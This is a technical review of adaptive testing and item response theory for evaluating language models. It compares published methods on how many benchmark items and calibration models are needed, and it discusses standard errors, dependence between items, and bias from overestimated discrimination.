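An adaptive test changes both which items a model takes and how its answers are scored. Hofmann and colleagues measured the effect of each change separately for their method, Fluid Benchmarking. They fitted a 2PL to each of six benchmarks using 102 pretrained models from the leaderboard. They left out fine-tuned models, which form clusters of near-copies, and relatives of the models they planned to test. They then tested 61 to 94 checkpoints from each of six training runs.

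Their two most relevant measures here are rank distance and variation, and lower is better for both. Rank distance measures validity by how far apart a model's ranks are on two benchmarks of the same capability, such as ARC and MMLU. Variation measures how much the score jumps between consecutive checkpoints, relative to its net change over training.

| Items and scoring | Rank distance, 10 items | Rank distance, 100 items | Variation, 10 items | Variation, 100 items |
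|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, accuracy | 20.0 | 16.9 | 29.0 | 19.8 |
| Random items, ability | 14.1 | 10.6 | 18.2 | 17.8 |
| Adaptive items, ability | 10.1 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 6.1 |

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that IRT scoring improves validity and adaptive selection reduces variance. This is about right at 100 items, where scoring accounts for 6.3 of the 8.2 ranks gained and selection for 11.7 of the 13.7 points of variation removed. But at ten items, scoring removes more of the variation than selection does. At 500 items, adaptive selection hardly improves validity (8.3 against 8.4).

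The variation measure seems unreliable. Accuracy on the full benchmarks scored 23.8, worse than the 10.2 for accuracy on 500 random items, and sampling noise can't explain the difference. The measure divides by the net change, which probably inflates the result when a model improved little over training.

A smooth curve can also be wrong. Hofmann and colleagues rejected a single scale for all six benchmarks. On that scale, Amber-6.7B's estimated ability on TruthfulQA rose during training, although the model was becoming less truthful. The shared scale gave most weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend.

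### Can the standard error be trusted?

An adaptive test calculates its standard error from the fitted parameters, so a poor fit can end the test too early. The largest check is *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, in which Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a system called ATLAS. They fitted the 3PL to five leaderboard benchmarks, using 3,467 to 4,680 models for each, and held out about a tenth of the models for testing. ATLAS picks at random among the five most informative items, and every test has 30 to 500 items.

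On HellaSwag, with a target standard error of 0.1, ATLAS needed 41 of 5,600 items on average. Its ability estimates differed by an average of 0.157 from those based on all 5,600 items, compared with 0.240 for estimates from 100 random items. Relaxing the target to 0.2 shortened the test to the 30-item minimum and raised the average difference only to 0.163.

If errors are roughly normal, a standard error of 0.1 implies an average error of about 0.08, half of ATLAS's actual average error. Much of the gap on HellaSwag arises because Li and colleagues used a different estimator for the full benchmark. When they used EAP for both, the error fell to 0.087. On WinoGrande and GSM8K it stayed near 0.14, so the standard errors there are probably too small, unless some models reached the 500-item limit before the target. The choice of IRT model also affects test length and accuracy. On WinoGrande,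 the 2PL needed 198 items to reach the target, compared with 70 for the 3PL, but its actual error was lower (0.121 against 0.155).

Fixed subsets sometimes matched or beat ATLAS, though with more items. On WinoGrande, metabench's main subset had an error of 0.152 with 133 items. On GSM8K it had an error of 0.103 with 237 items, while ATLAS's 70 items did no better than 100 random ones (both 0.150). The HellaSwag comparison is harder to believe, because metabench's second subset had an error of 1.57, while calling every model average would give an error of about 0.8. Li and colleagues attribute the 1.57 to poor item coverage, but a mismatch between the two ability scales seems more likely.

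ATLAS was less successful at predicting full scores. On GSM8K, its predictions were off by an average of 3.9 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for 100 random items. On HellaSwag, the average error was 2.0 points for ATLAS and 2.4 for the random items.

### Scores between 0 and 1

Summaries and translations rarely come out simply right or wrong. Evaluators usually score them on a continuous scale, with a formula that compares the text to a reference or with a judge model. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, extend adaptive testing to such scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They keep the logistic curve, but it now gives the expected score μ instead of the chance of passing. Actual scores follow a normal distribution around μ with variance kμ(1 − μ), where k measures how noisy the benchmark's scores are. The information of an item is then

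I(θ) = μ(1 − μ) / k

This is the 2PL formula with a² = 1/k. All items in a benchmark share the same k, so the test chooses by difficulty alone. A typical k in the data was about 0.1, so an item whose difficulty matches the model's ability gives 2.5 units of information, ten times as much as a similarly matched pass-or-fail item with a = 1.

The exact formula has a second term, (1 − 2μ)²/2, because the spread of the scores also depends on ability. Balkır and colleagues drop it. For eight of their nine combinations of dataset and metric, this leaves the order of the items unchanged. On the ninth, where models had to find personal information in documents, keeping the term when choosing items lowered the rank correlation from 0.67 to 0.38, because it made the test more likely to choose items whose scores were almost certain in advance.

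Their stopping rule targets the ranking. For two neighboring models i and j, the probability that i is better is

Φ((θᵢ − θⱼ) / √(SEᵢ² + SEⱼ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the estimates are 0.8 and 0.5. With standard errors of 0.2 the probability is 86%, so testing continues. With standard errors of 0.1 it is 98%, which passes the 97.5% threshold, and the pair is settled. Until then, the next item goes to whichever model offers the larger reduction in uncertainty per dollar, which often means the cheaper one. If the money runs out first, the two models count as tied.

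Balkır and colleagues used an adaptive test to rank four new models at a time, with a budget equal to about 20 items per model. Its rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.75 with the full ranking, compared with 0.71 for a fixed subset of highly discriminating items and 0.62 for random items. The adaptive test and the fixed subset each won on four of the nine combinations. The adaptive test was right on 99% of the pairs it ordered confidently, but it declared 51% of all pairs tied, compared with 26% in the full evaluation. Calibration took the equivalent of 68 full runs per dataset, so the method saves work overall only after about 70 evaluations.

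### Several abilities and unequal costs

When an IRT model has several abilities, an item can be informative about one and uninformative about another. Fisher information is then a matrix, and the test needs a rule for which uncertainty to reduce. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) uses V-optimality, which chooses the item that most reduces the total variance of the predictions the test is meant to make. Suppose those predictions depend equally on language and mathematics, and the variance of the ability estimate is 0.2 for language and 1.0 for mathematics. A language item with 0.5 units of information lowers the total variance by 0.02. A mathematics item with only 0.3 units lowers it by 0.23, so the test picks the mathematics item. With a single ability, V-optimality picks the item with the most Fisher information.

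They tested this on WILD, their dataset of answers from 65 models to 109,564 items in 163 tasks. Their IRT model has one general ability that affects every item and two further abilities that matter more for some items than for others. In each trial, 55 models were the source models and the other ten were the targets. The test drew its items from 16 tasks and predicted each target model's scores on 112 other tasks. The average error was under 7 percentage points after 16 items and under 6 after 128.

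Part of that error is unavoidable. Each task's true score came from only 128 items, so at a pass rate of 70% even a perfect prediction would miss by about 3 points on average. The 112 tasks were new only to the target model. The source models had answered all of them, so the method can't predict scores on a task that no model has run. At 16 items, a 2PL with one ability did about as well as the model with extra abilities, which was clearly better only on longer tests.

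Tests with the same number of items can also differ greatly in cost. For GPT-4o, an average item from "buggy tables", a hard reasoning task, costs 60 times as much as an MMLU question on world religions. Krumdick and colleagues therefore divide each item's selection score by the average number of tokens the source models used on it. Suppose one item gives 0.8 units of information for 6,000 tokens and another gives 0.2 for 100 tokens. The ordinary rule picks the first, but the cost-aware rule picks the second, because 60 items like it would give 12 units for the same 6,000 tokens.

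This reduced the number of tokens needed to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 to 22,000. The test used more items, but much shorter ones. Choosing items only for their low token count worked far worse, because many of them were uninformative.

Cost-aware selection also changes the content of the test. The ordinary rule often chose intermediate algebra and DROP, a reading benchmark that requires arithmetic. Neither was among the ten tasks the cost-aware rule chose most often, which included more short questions from SQuAD and MMLU's miscellaneous category. The predicted score on long problems then depends on their past correlation with short ones, so it might be too low for a model that had improved only at long problems. WILD consists mostly of short tasks and excludes reasoning models, whose token use can vary widely. A small check with one reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found no significant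 loss of accuracy on 16 tasks.

### Adaptive or fixed?

Adaptive tests generally get more precision from each item, but their advantage over a good fixed subset can be small or absent. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* compared the two on a data-analysis agent at Meta, using 287 runs of a 519-question benchmark for calibration and 287 later runs for testing. With 100 questions, an adaptive test based on the one-parameter model estimated the full score with an average error of 2.92 points, almost the same as random questions (2.94). A fixed subset spread over difficulty levels had an error of 2.65. An adaptive test based on a model with several abilities had a much lower error, 1.97, but Meta's team deployed the fixed subset because it was simpler to operate.

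Speed is one practical reason to prefer a fixed subset. An adaptive test must wait for each answer before choosing the next item, and Ling and colleagues list this delay among its main drawbacks. If an agent needs five minutes per task, 100 tasks in sequence take more than eight hours, whereas the tasks in a fixed subset can all run at once. Choosing items in batches of, say, ten saves most of that time and probably loses little precision after the first batch. The delay hardly matters when a small model is answering short questions.

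Comparing models is also harder when they have taken different items. An adaptive test aims for items that each model has about an even chance of passing, so weak and strong models can end up with similar pass rates, and comparing them then depends on the item difficulties. Errors in those difficulties can change the ranking, which can't happen on a fixed subset scored with the 2PL because difficulty does not enter the weighted score. For example, if calibration overstates the difficulty of all the hard items by 0.5, a strong model that takes only those items gets an ability estimate about 0.5 too high, while the estimate for a weaker model that takes easy items is unaffected.

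Overestimated discrimination may be a bigger problem for an adaptive test than for a fixed subset, because the adaptive test searches the whole pool for the items with the highest information in every round. When Li and colleagues calibrated ARC on models released before May 2024 and tested later ones, the average ability error was 0.126, compared with 0.084 for a random split.

However, fixed subsets aren't necessarily safer with unfamiliar models. Balkır and colleagues calibrated on three model families and ranked three models from other families. The fixed subset ranked the models perfectly on five of the nine combinations, but in nearly reverse order on TruthfulQA under both metrics. The adaptive test had correlations of 0.57 and 0.87 on TruthfulQA, and a higher average across all nine combinations (0.76 against 0.63). This is weak evidence, because with only three models, a single swapped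 pair changes the correlation by 0.67.

Adaptive tests spread exposure across more of the benchmark, which makes it harder for developers to train on the exact items their model will get. In ATLAS, two models shared between 11% and 24% of their items on average, whereas two random sets of 41 HellaSwag items would share less than 1%. Models of similar ability also tend to get similar items, so the hardest informative items will appear repeatedly in tests of the leading models.

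## How few items are enough?

A standard error of 0.3 in ability requires about 11 units of information, or 20 items with a = 1.5 whose difficulty equals the model's ability. To compare this with a random sample, suppose the items in a large benchmark all have a = 1.5, their difficulties are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the model's ability is 0. One unit of ability then corresponds to about 17 percentage points in the score on the full benchmark, so a standard error of 0.3 corresponds to about 5 points.

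The simplest short test draws n items at random and reports the share p that the model passes. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). In this example p is 0.5, and it takes more than 90 random items to match the precision of the 20 well-placed ones. Scoring the random items by ability would reduce that to 43, because the ability estimate adjusts for whether the drawn items happened to be easy or hard. Choosing the items reduces it further, to 20. A real test would gain less, because the item parameters are estimates.

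For a model that passes 70% of items, a plain average needs about 230 random items for a standard error of 3 points, 525 for 2 points and 2,100 for 1 point. The size of the benchmark hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it. Drawing n of N items multiplies the standard error by √(1 − n/N), so sampling half the benchmark lowers it by 29%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual error bars are unreliable below a few hundred items. For example, a model that passes 20 out of 20 items would get an error bar of zero.

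A rough ranking needs much less information. If the models' abilities have a standard deviation of 1 and every estimate has a standard error of s, the correlation between estimated and true ability is 1/√(1 + s²). A correlation of 0.90 therefore requires a standard error of at most 0.48, which takes 4.3 units of information. Eight items with a = 1.5, or two with a = 3, would provide that at the right difficulty.

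### Six safety benchmarks

Spagliardi and colleagues measured how many items an adaptive test needs for its ranking of models to reach a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the full-benchmark ranking. They had results from 29 to 82 models per benchmark, held out ten models at a time and averaged over 70 to 100 random splits. In the table, the fifth column gives the correlation for the same number of randomly chosen items, and the sixth gives the longest test they tried at which the adaptive method still led. The last column gives the coefficient of variation of the items' discriminations (their standard deviation divided by their mean).

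| Benchmark | Items | Models | Adaptive items for 0.90 | Random items, same number | Adaptive leads up to | Spread of discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 82 | 6 | 0.74 | 38 | 0.92 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 77 | 51 | 0.79 | 260 | 0.69 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 77 | 17 | 0.92 | 9 | 0.61 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 29 | over 3,000 | 0.97 | 68 | 0.93 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 77 | 20 | 0.75 | 63 | 0.46 |
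| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 | 29 | 78 | 0.86 | 234 | 0.97 |

Using six adaptive items shortens AIR-Bench, a collection of requests from 314 categories of risk, by 99.9%. But 38 random items, also less than 1% of the benchmark, already gave a correlation of 0.93. WMDP-Bio, which tests knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon, needed 13 times as many adaptive items as AIR-Bench. On HarmBench, choosing items had almost no benefit.

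On SafetyBench, random selection reached a correlation of 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive test was still at 0.82 after 3,000. The adaptive test was ahead at 19 items, with a correlation of about 0.71 against 0.46 for random items, but it had not improved by 68 items. The choice of items is probably the cause, because with only 19 source models the adaptive test will often have picked items whose discrimination was overestimated. The scoring probably isn't, because random items did equally well whether Spagliardi and colleagues scored them by ability or by accuracy.

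Spagliardi and colleagues paid about $100 to run 29 models on all of SafetyBench and WMDP-Bio, or roughly $3.50 per model, so shortening the tests saved little money. Short tests matter more when each item needs a human judge or a long agent run.

### Can the spread of discrimination predict the savings?

Information grows with the square of discrimination, so a benchmark with a few very discriminating items should be easy to shorten. Suppose one item in twenty has a = 3 and the others have a = 0.75. If every item's difficulty matches the model's ability, one of the best items gives about nine times the mean information per item. If every item had the same discrimination, an evaluator could gain only by choosing items whose difficulty is close to the model's ability.

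Spagliardi and colleagues propose the coefficient of variation as a rule of thumb for where adaptive selection will help, and they acknowledge that it fails on two of their six benchmarks. On SimpleSafety, which has the most uniform items, the adaptive test still beat random items by 0.16. HarmBench has a moderate spread and showed no gain. I would add WMDP-Bio to the exceptions, since it has the widest spread but the adaptive test led by only 0.04.

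One reason may be that the measure uses fitted discriminations, and noise in the calibration is enough to spread those out. The two benchmarks with only 29 models have the two highest values in the table. A wide spread can therefore mean that a few items are much better than the rest, or that the calibration used too few models to tell.

Ramprasath's *How Many Items Do You Really Need?*, a Stanford course project, reports a much stronger relationship. Across six benchmarks, the more discrimination was concentrated in a few items, the smaller the share of items needed for a rank correlation above 0.95 (correlation −0.94). A 565-item version of MMLU needed 28 items, while BBQ, a test of social bias, did not reach that level with 500 of its 1,000. This evidence is weak because Ramprasath chose the items and tested them on the same 42 to 91 models, and some fitted discriminations exceeded 100.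 At a discrimination of 100, the chance of passing rises from 1% to 99% within a tenth of a unit of ability, which almost certainly reflects overfitting. Holding out some source models and trying the short test on them is a safer guide to how many items are needed, and it requires no new model runs.

### Eight safety benchmarks and 192 models

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had more source models and report score errors as well as rank correlations. In each of 20 random splits, they calibrated on three quarters of the models and tested on the rest. They used a regression to predict full scores from the short-test results. They did the same for random tests with the same number of items from each benchmark, so only the choice of items differed. The table shows their three fixed 25-item tests, with root mean squared errors in percentage points.

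| Test | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 4.7 | 6.2 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 4.1 | 4.8 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 6.5 | 6.7 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The truthfulness test has the smallest error and the lowest rank correlation, probably because the models' truthfulness scores are closer together. For contextual harm, choosing the items made hardly any difference.

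Adaptive tests needed even fewer items on some benchmarks. Ten adaptive items predicted the full scores on HarmBench, OR-Bench-Hard and SORRY-Bench, another test of refusals, with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. The rankings they produced correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with those from the full benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe this as a cost reduction of 97% to 99%, but any ten-item test would achieve most of that reduction. If error falls with the square root of test length, 15 to 23 random items would be as accurate as the ten adaptive ones.

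That rule somewhat underestimates how many random items are needed to match adaptive ones. On the average of all eight benchmarks, 25 adaptive items had 22% less error than 25 random ones. The rule implies that 41 random items would match them, but it took about 55. Even using 30 random items per benchmark, though, would cut the number of items by 90% on HarmBench and 98% on OR-Bench-Hard.

The advantage of adaptive selection on those three benchmarks shrank to between 4% and 21% at 25 items, and by 50 items random sampling did about as well on most of the eight benchmarks. Averaged over all eight, the fixed test did better than random items at lengths of 10 to 50 and worse on longer tests, while the adaptive test stayed ahead up to about 100 items. The adaptive test had a larger advantage in ranking, where 25 adaptive items gave a correlation of 0.92 and random sampling took 75 to 100 items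 to match it.

How the benchmarks were combined mattered more than how the items were chosen. Refusals raise scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench but lower them on OR-Bench-Hard, so a plain average of the three cancels much of the difference between models. With 25 adaptive items, the ranking by that average had a correlation of 0.79 with the ranking from all items. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging raised the correlation to 0.96. Across all eight benchmarks, the same reversal raised the correlation for 25 random items from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger gain than any selection method gave.

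### What a high rank correlation can hide

A rank correlation depends on how far apart the models are. In the earlier example, the abilities had a standard deviation of 1, and a standard error of 0.48 gave a correlation of 0.90. Among leading models whose abilities have a standard deviation of 0.3, the same test would give a correlation of 0.53. It would put two models 0.3 apart in the right order only 67% of the time. Reaching a correlation of 0.90 within this group would take 11 times as much information.

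The standard error also tends to be larger at the top of the ability range, where few items are hard enough. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026), which adds error estimates to a neural version of IRT, calculated item information at five ability levels between the weakest and the strongest model. Many items had almost zero estimated information, especially at the lowest and highest levels.

Widely spaced ability estimates don't prove that a test separates the best models. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models had safety scores above 95%, while their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues take this as a sign that IRT distinguishes models that the raw score does not. But a model with a score of 99.9% failed one of the 1,000 items, so one more failure would noticeably lower its estimate.

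In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) looked at pairs of models instead. They used leaderboard results from several hundred models, 300 of them as source models, and compared choosing items at random with several other selection methods. For each test length, they found the smallest gap in full-benchmark accuracy at which the short test ordered two models correctly at least 80% of the time.

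With ten items, no method could detect gaps below 3.5 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and only Anchor Points came close to that figure. Anchor Points groups items on which the source models' confidence rises and falls together, and takes one item from the center of each group. It also scores each model by the probability the model gives to the correct answer. This probability carries more information than a pass or a fail, but it isn't available for many closed models. On the original MMLU, ten items chosen by the tinyBenchmarks method could detect a gap of 12.5 points, and ten random items a gap of 20.

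By 250 items, random sampling was competitive on the three larger benchmarks, and every method could detect gaps of about 2 points. With 500 items, many methods, including random sampling, correctly ranked models 2 points apart on MMLU-Pro more than 90% of the time.

The rank correlations were a poor guide to these limits. Ten Anchor Points items had a Kendall correlation of 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and 0.43 on GPQA (graduate-level science questions), but the smallest detectable gap was about 6 points on both.

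Models of the same size are harder to rank because their scores are closer. Among 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters, 51% of pairs were within 5 points on MMLU-Pro, too close for any 25-item test to order reliably. With 1,000 items, most methods could detect a 2-point gap, but 21% of pairs were closer than that. The top model was easier to place than those in the middle because it was more than 5 points ahead of two thirds of the others.

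A simple formula gives similar numbers. When two models take the same n random items, the standard error of the difference in their scores is √((d − g²)/n), where d is the share of items that only one of them passes and g is the true gap. In the example benchmark, d is about 23% for two models near ability 0. If the true gap is 2 points, ordering them correctly 80% of the time takes about 400 items. A 2-point lead needs about 2,200 items to exceed 1.96 standard errors, the usual criterion for statistical significance.

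Perfectly placed items would reduce both numbers by slightly more than half. This reduction is smaller than the drop from over 90 items to 20 because both models are already tested on the same randomly drawn items.

*Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) shows the same contrast on a benchmark of 899 items. Random halves ranked the top ten models much as the full set did, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.89, and kept the same leader 94% of the time. But even the full benchmark could not distinguish models less than about 2 points apart. The 0.89 is also inflated because each half was compared with a full set that contains it.

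Showing that two models differ is much easier than showing which is better. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 40 items from each of their eight benchmarks and could distinguish 99.5% of 8,911 pairs of models on at least one. Of the 41 remaining pairs, 24 consisted of two versions or sizes of a model from the same developer.

### When information stops adding up

Item information adds up only if the residuals u − P are uncorrelated once ability is given. If each of n items has information I and every pair has a residual correlation of ρ, the effective information is

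nI / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this approaches I/ρ. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the same limit for human ratings, showing that correlated observations carry no more information than 1/ρ independent ones. The table shows the effect of ρ = 0.01 on items with a = 1.5 whose difficulty matches the model's ability.

| Items | Standard error if independent | Standard error with ρ = 0.01 |
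|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.13 |

A weak correlation between all items thus hardly affects a 20-item test, but it makes a 1,000-item test much less precise than it appears. Strong correlations within small groups of items are a bigger problem for short tests. Test designers have long known this from reading exams. *A Novel and Highly Effective Bayesian Sampling Algorithm* explains that treating several questions about one passage as independent overstates both the information and the precision of the ability estimate.

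Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how the number of sources affects the precision of AI benchmark scores. GSM-Symbolic generates many variants of each math problem from a template. One small model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation between draws of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The effect was weaker on SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software. Forty tasks from two code repositories were about as informative as 26 tasks drawn at random, and spreading the 40 over eight repositories was slightly better than drawing them at random. Fisher information does not depend on where an item comes from, so a limit on items per source is a sensible precaution.

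Overlap between questions can also make a large benchmark much less informative than its size suggests. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and answers within a rule had a correlation of about 0.9. As a result, its thousands of questions gave only as much information as about 130 independent ones. Accounting for this overlap increased the 95% margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 points, too wide to separate Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, which scored within a point of each other.

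ρ is harder to measure when nobody knows which items share a source. Fitting the 2PL and averaging the correlations between the source models' residuals over every pair of items doesn't work if the items are about equally informative. Maximum likelihood makes each model's weighted residuals sum to zero, which forces the average correlation close to −1/(n − 1), however strong the real dependence is. Adding 1/(n − 1) to correct for this therefore always gives roughly zero.

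Christensen, Makransky and Horton (2017) discuss this negative bias in *Critical Values for Yen's Q3* and recommend comparing each item pair's correlation with the average. This can reveal pairs that are unusually alike, but not a dependence that all the items share, because the ability estimate already includes it. Comparing subsets with the full benchmark won't reveal it either, since the full-benchmark estimate contains the same error. A better check is to compare ability estimates from different benchmarks of the same skill.

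Li and colleagues found average residual correlations of only 0.002 to 0.004 and concluded that independence holds reasonably well. The averages are weak evidence, for the reason above, but the small number of unusual pairs is more reassuring. About 1% of HellaSwag pairs and 0.2% of GSM8K pairs had correlations more than 0.2 above the average. A random 41-item HellaSwag test would contain about eight such pairs, which would raise the variance of the ability estimate by roughly a tenth.

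The limit of I/ρ from shared dependence applies when estimating the broader ability that the benchmark is supposed to represent, but not the full-benchmark score. For example, a thousand algebra questions can measure algebra skill very precisely but mathematical ability only roughly. Random items give an unbiased estimate of the full-benchmark score however correlated the answers are, and the error shrinks to zero as the sample approaches the whole benchmark.

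### Test length by purpose

The table gives approximate test lengths for items that don't overlap heavily. The figures for chosen items also assume good calibration and target models similar to the source models. Halving the gap between two models roughly quadruples the number of items needed to tell them apart, so a 1-point gap would often require more items than the benchmark has.

| Purpose | Chosen items | Random items | Basis |
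|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse ranking of widely spread models (correlation about 0.9) | 6–80 | 20–250, but over 500 on SafetyBench | Spagliardi and colleagues |
| Score within about 5 points | 25 | 40–85 | Fonseca Rivera and colleagues; plain-average formula |
| Score within 2 to 3 points | About 100, with an IRT-based estimator | 230–525 | Maia Polo and colleagues; plain-average formula |
| Two models 5 points apart, right order 80% of the time | About 50 | About 100 | Yauney and colleagues |
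| Two close frontier models 2 points apart, right order 80% of the time | 250–500 | 250–500 | Yauney and colleagues |
| Two close frontier models 2 points apart, statistically significant | About 1,000 at best | About 2,200 | Calculation for the example benchmark |

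## How many past models are needed to estimate the item parameters?

A common guideline in human testing is that accurate item parameters require more than 500 test-takers and more than 20 items (*Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement*, 2024). AI benchmarks usually have many items and few models. The Stanford AIMS Lab lists responses from 93 models to 4,751 items for BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, and from 14 agents to 812 tasks for WebArena, where agents use websites. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) estimated parameters for 41,871 items from only 12 models. Metabench is the main exception, since Kipnis and colleagues had data from more than 5,000 models.

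Adding items can't make up for having too few models. Every item has its own a and b, so a thousand more items add two thousand unknowns. Other items help only indirectly, by making the estimates of the models' abilities more certain. On WebArena, both parameters of a task must be estimated from 14 results.

Asking the same models again doesn't solve the problem either. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that repeated queries may reduce the noise in a model's answers but don't add independent test-takers. If a weak model happens to know one obscure fact, repeating the question will only reproduce the same exception.

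### How precise are a and b?

If the abilities are known, estimating an item's parameters is a logistic regression of its answers on ability. That is a fair approximation when a benchmark has thousands of items. For an item whose difficulty is in the middle of the source models' abilities, the standard error of the discrimination is about

SE(a) = 1 / √(Σ (θ − b)²P(1 − P))

where the sum runs over the source models. A model with θ = b contributes nothing, because its chance of passing is one half whatever the slope. A model far from b contributes little, because it almost always passes or almost always fails. With a = 1.5, the most useful models are about 1.6 units above or below the item's difficulty.

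The table gives standard errors for an average item and a hard one, both with a = 1.5. The source models are independent, and their abilities follow a standard normal distribution.

| Source models | SE of a (b = 0) | SE of b (b = 0) | SE of a (b = 2) | SE of b (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 500 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
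| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

With 100 models, an estimate of the discrimination a that is one standard error too high would be 1.83 instead of 1.5, which overstates the item's peak information by 49%. Estimates for the hard item have much larger errors because only about ten of the 100 models pass it.

Source models are rarely independent. Many are versions, sizes or fine-tuned copies of one another, and related models tend to fail the same items. The formula for correlated items applies here too, with models in place of items. Suppose 150 models come from 15 families of ten, and the residuals of two models from the same family have a correlation of 0.3 on an item. The 150 models then provide about as much information as 41 independent ones, and the standard error of *a* for the average item rises from 0.27 to 0.51. Agents raise the same problem because each row of the response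 matrix usually represents a model combined with a scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop), so ten scaffolds around one model produce ten rows that are not independent.

Recording the probability a model gives to the correct answer can provide more information than recording only whether it answered correctly. In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, adding models with recorded probabilities improved the item parameter estimates more than adding models with right-or-wrong answers. But the gain is partly due to the simulations' assumption that the probabilities were less noisy than the right-or-wrong answers and had the same average. These probabilities are also hard to define for models that reason before answering.

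### Items that maximum likelihood can't fit

With few models, some items have no finite maximum-likelihood estimate. Suppose five models have abilities −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and only the two strongest pass an item. If the difficulty b is 0.5, between the two groups, the likelihood of these five answers is 0.24 with discrimination a = 1, 0.48 with a = 2, 0.85 with a = 5 and 0.99 with a = 10. The likelihood keeps rising toward 1 as the curve approaches a vertical step, so no finite value of a maximizes it. The answers don't determine the difficulty either, because with a steep enough curve any value between 0 and 1 fits almost perfectly.

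An item that only the strongest source model passes also splits the models perfectly by ability, so its discrimination looks infinite even though the estimate depends on a single right answer. Very hard and very easy items are especially prone to this because few models fall on one side of the split.

The likelihood keeps rising as an item's difficulty b goes to minus infinity if every model passes the item, or to plus infinity if every model fails it. Evaluators usually drop both kinds of item before fitting. This is harmless for the current models, but it removes the items that only a future, stronger model could pass.

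More models reduce these problems but don't guarantee that the software will work. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) used results from 2,211 models on six leaderboard benchmarks. The widely used R package mirt failed to converge on the four largest, which had 1,192 to 12,032 items. They attribute the failures to ill-conditioned data, such as items on which nearly all models scored the same. A faster Python package, py-irt, finished but was much less accurate on synthetic data. Their algorithm ran 41 to 86 times faster than the fastest alternative on the six benchmarks.

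### Why the best-looking items disappoint

Even when every estimate is finite, selection can strongly favor items whose discrimination is overestimated. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, all with true parameters a = 1.5 and b = 0, and the evaluator calibrates them on 100 independent models. The estimates of a will scatter around 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.33. The 25 items with the highest estimates are no better than the rest, but their estimates will average about 2.27, so the calculated information of the short test will be 2.3 times its true value. A larger pool makes the bias worse. The 25 highest estimates would average 2.08 in a pool of 250 such items and 2.52 in a pool of 10,000.

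Real items do differ, so some of the apparent advantage is genuine. If the true discriminations have a standard deviation of τ and the estimation errors one of s, the share of an item's apparent advantage over the average item that is real is, on average,

τ² / (τ² + s²)

The next table applies this to the 25 highest of 1,000 items. The items' true discriminations have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and both the true values and the errors are assumed to be normally distributed.

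| Source models | Average estimated a of the 25 | Average true a of the 25 | Share of calculated information that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 41% |
| 100 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 73% |
| 500 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 93% |

Even with 25 source models, the chosen items are better than random ones, whose average discrimination is 1.5. The larger problem is that the stated precision is too high. The chosen items provide only 41% of the calculated information, so the true standard error of the ability estimate is about 1.6 times the calculated one. The calculation is also optimistic because it leaves out perfect splits and related models.

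### The split-half experiment

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this bias on real data. They randomly split their source models in half and fitted the 2PL to each half. They took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first fit and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the second, averaging over ten random splits.

| Benchmark | Discrimination retained without priors | Discrimination retained with priors |
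|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Without priors, an AdvBench item with an estimated discrimination of 5 in one half would therefore have about 1.4 in the other. At the item's difficulty, its information would be only about 8% of the value calculated from the estimate of 5.

The priors are a log-normal distribution for the discrimination and a normal distribution for the item's intercept, −ab. They penalize extreme values. In the example with five models, if the prior for log a is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and b stays at 0.5, the most probable value of a is about 1.3 instead of infinity. When many models have taken an item, their answers outweigh the prior, which is why Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that most estimates hardly changed.

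Even at 68% to 76% retention, the calculated standard errors are too small by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 1.5. But each half had fewer than 100 models, so a calibration on all the models should do better.

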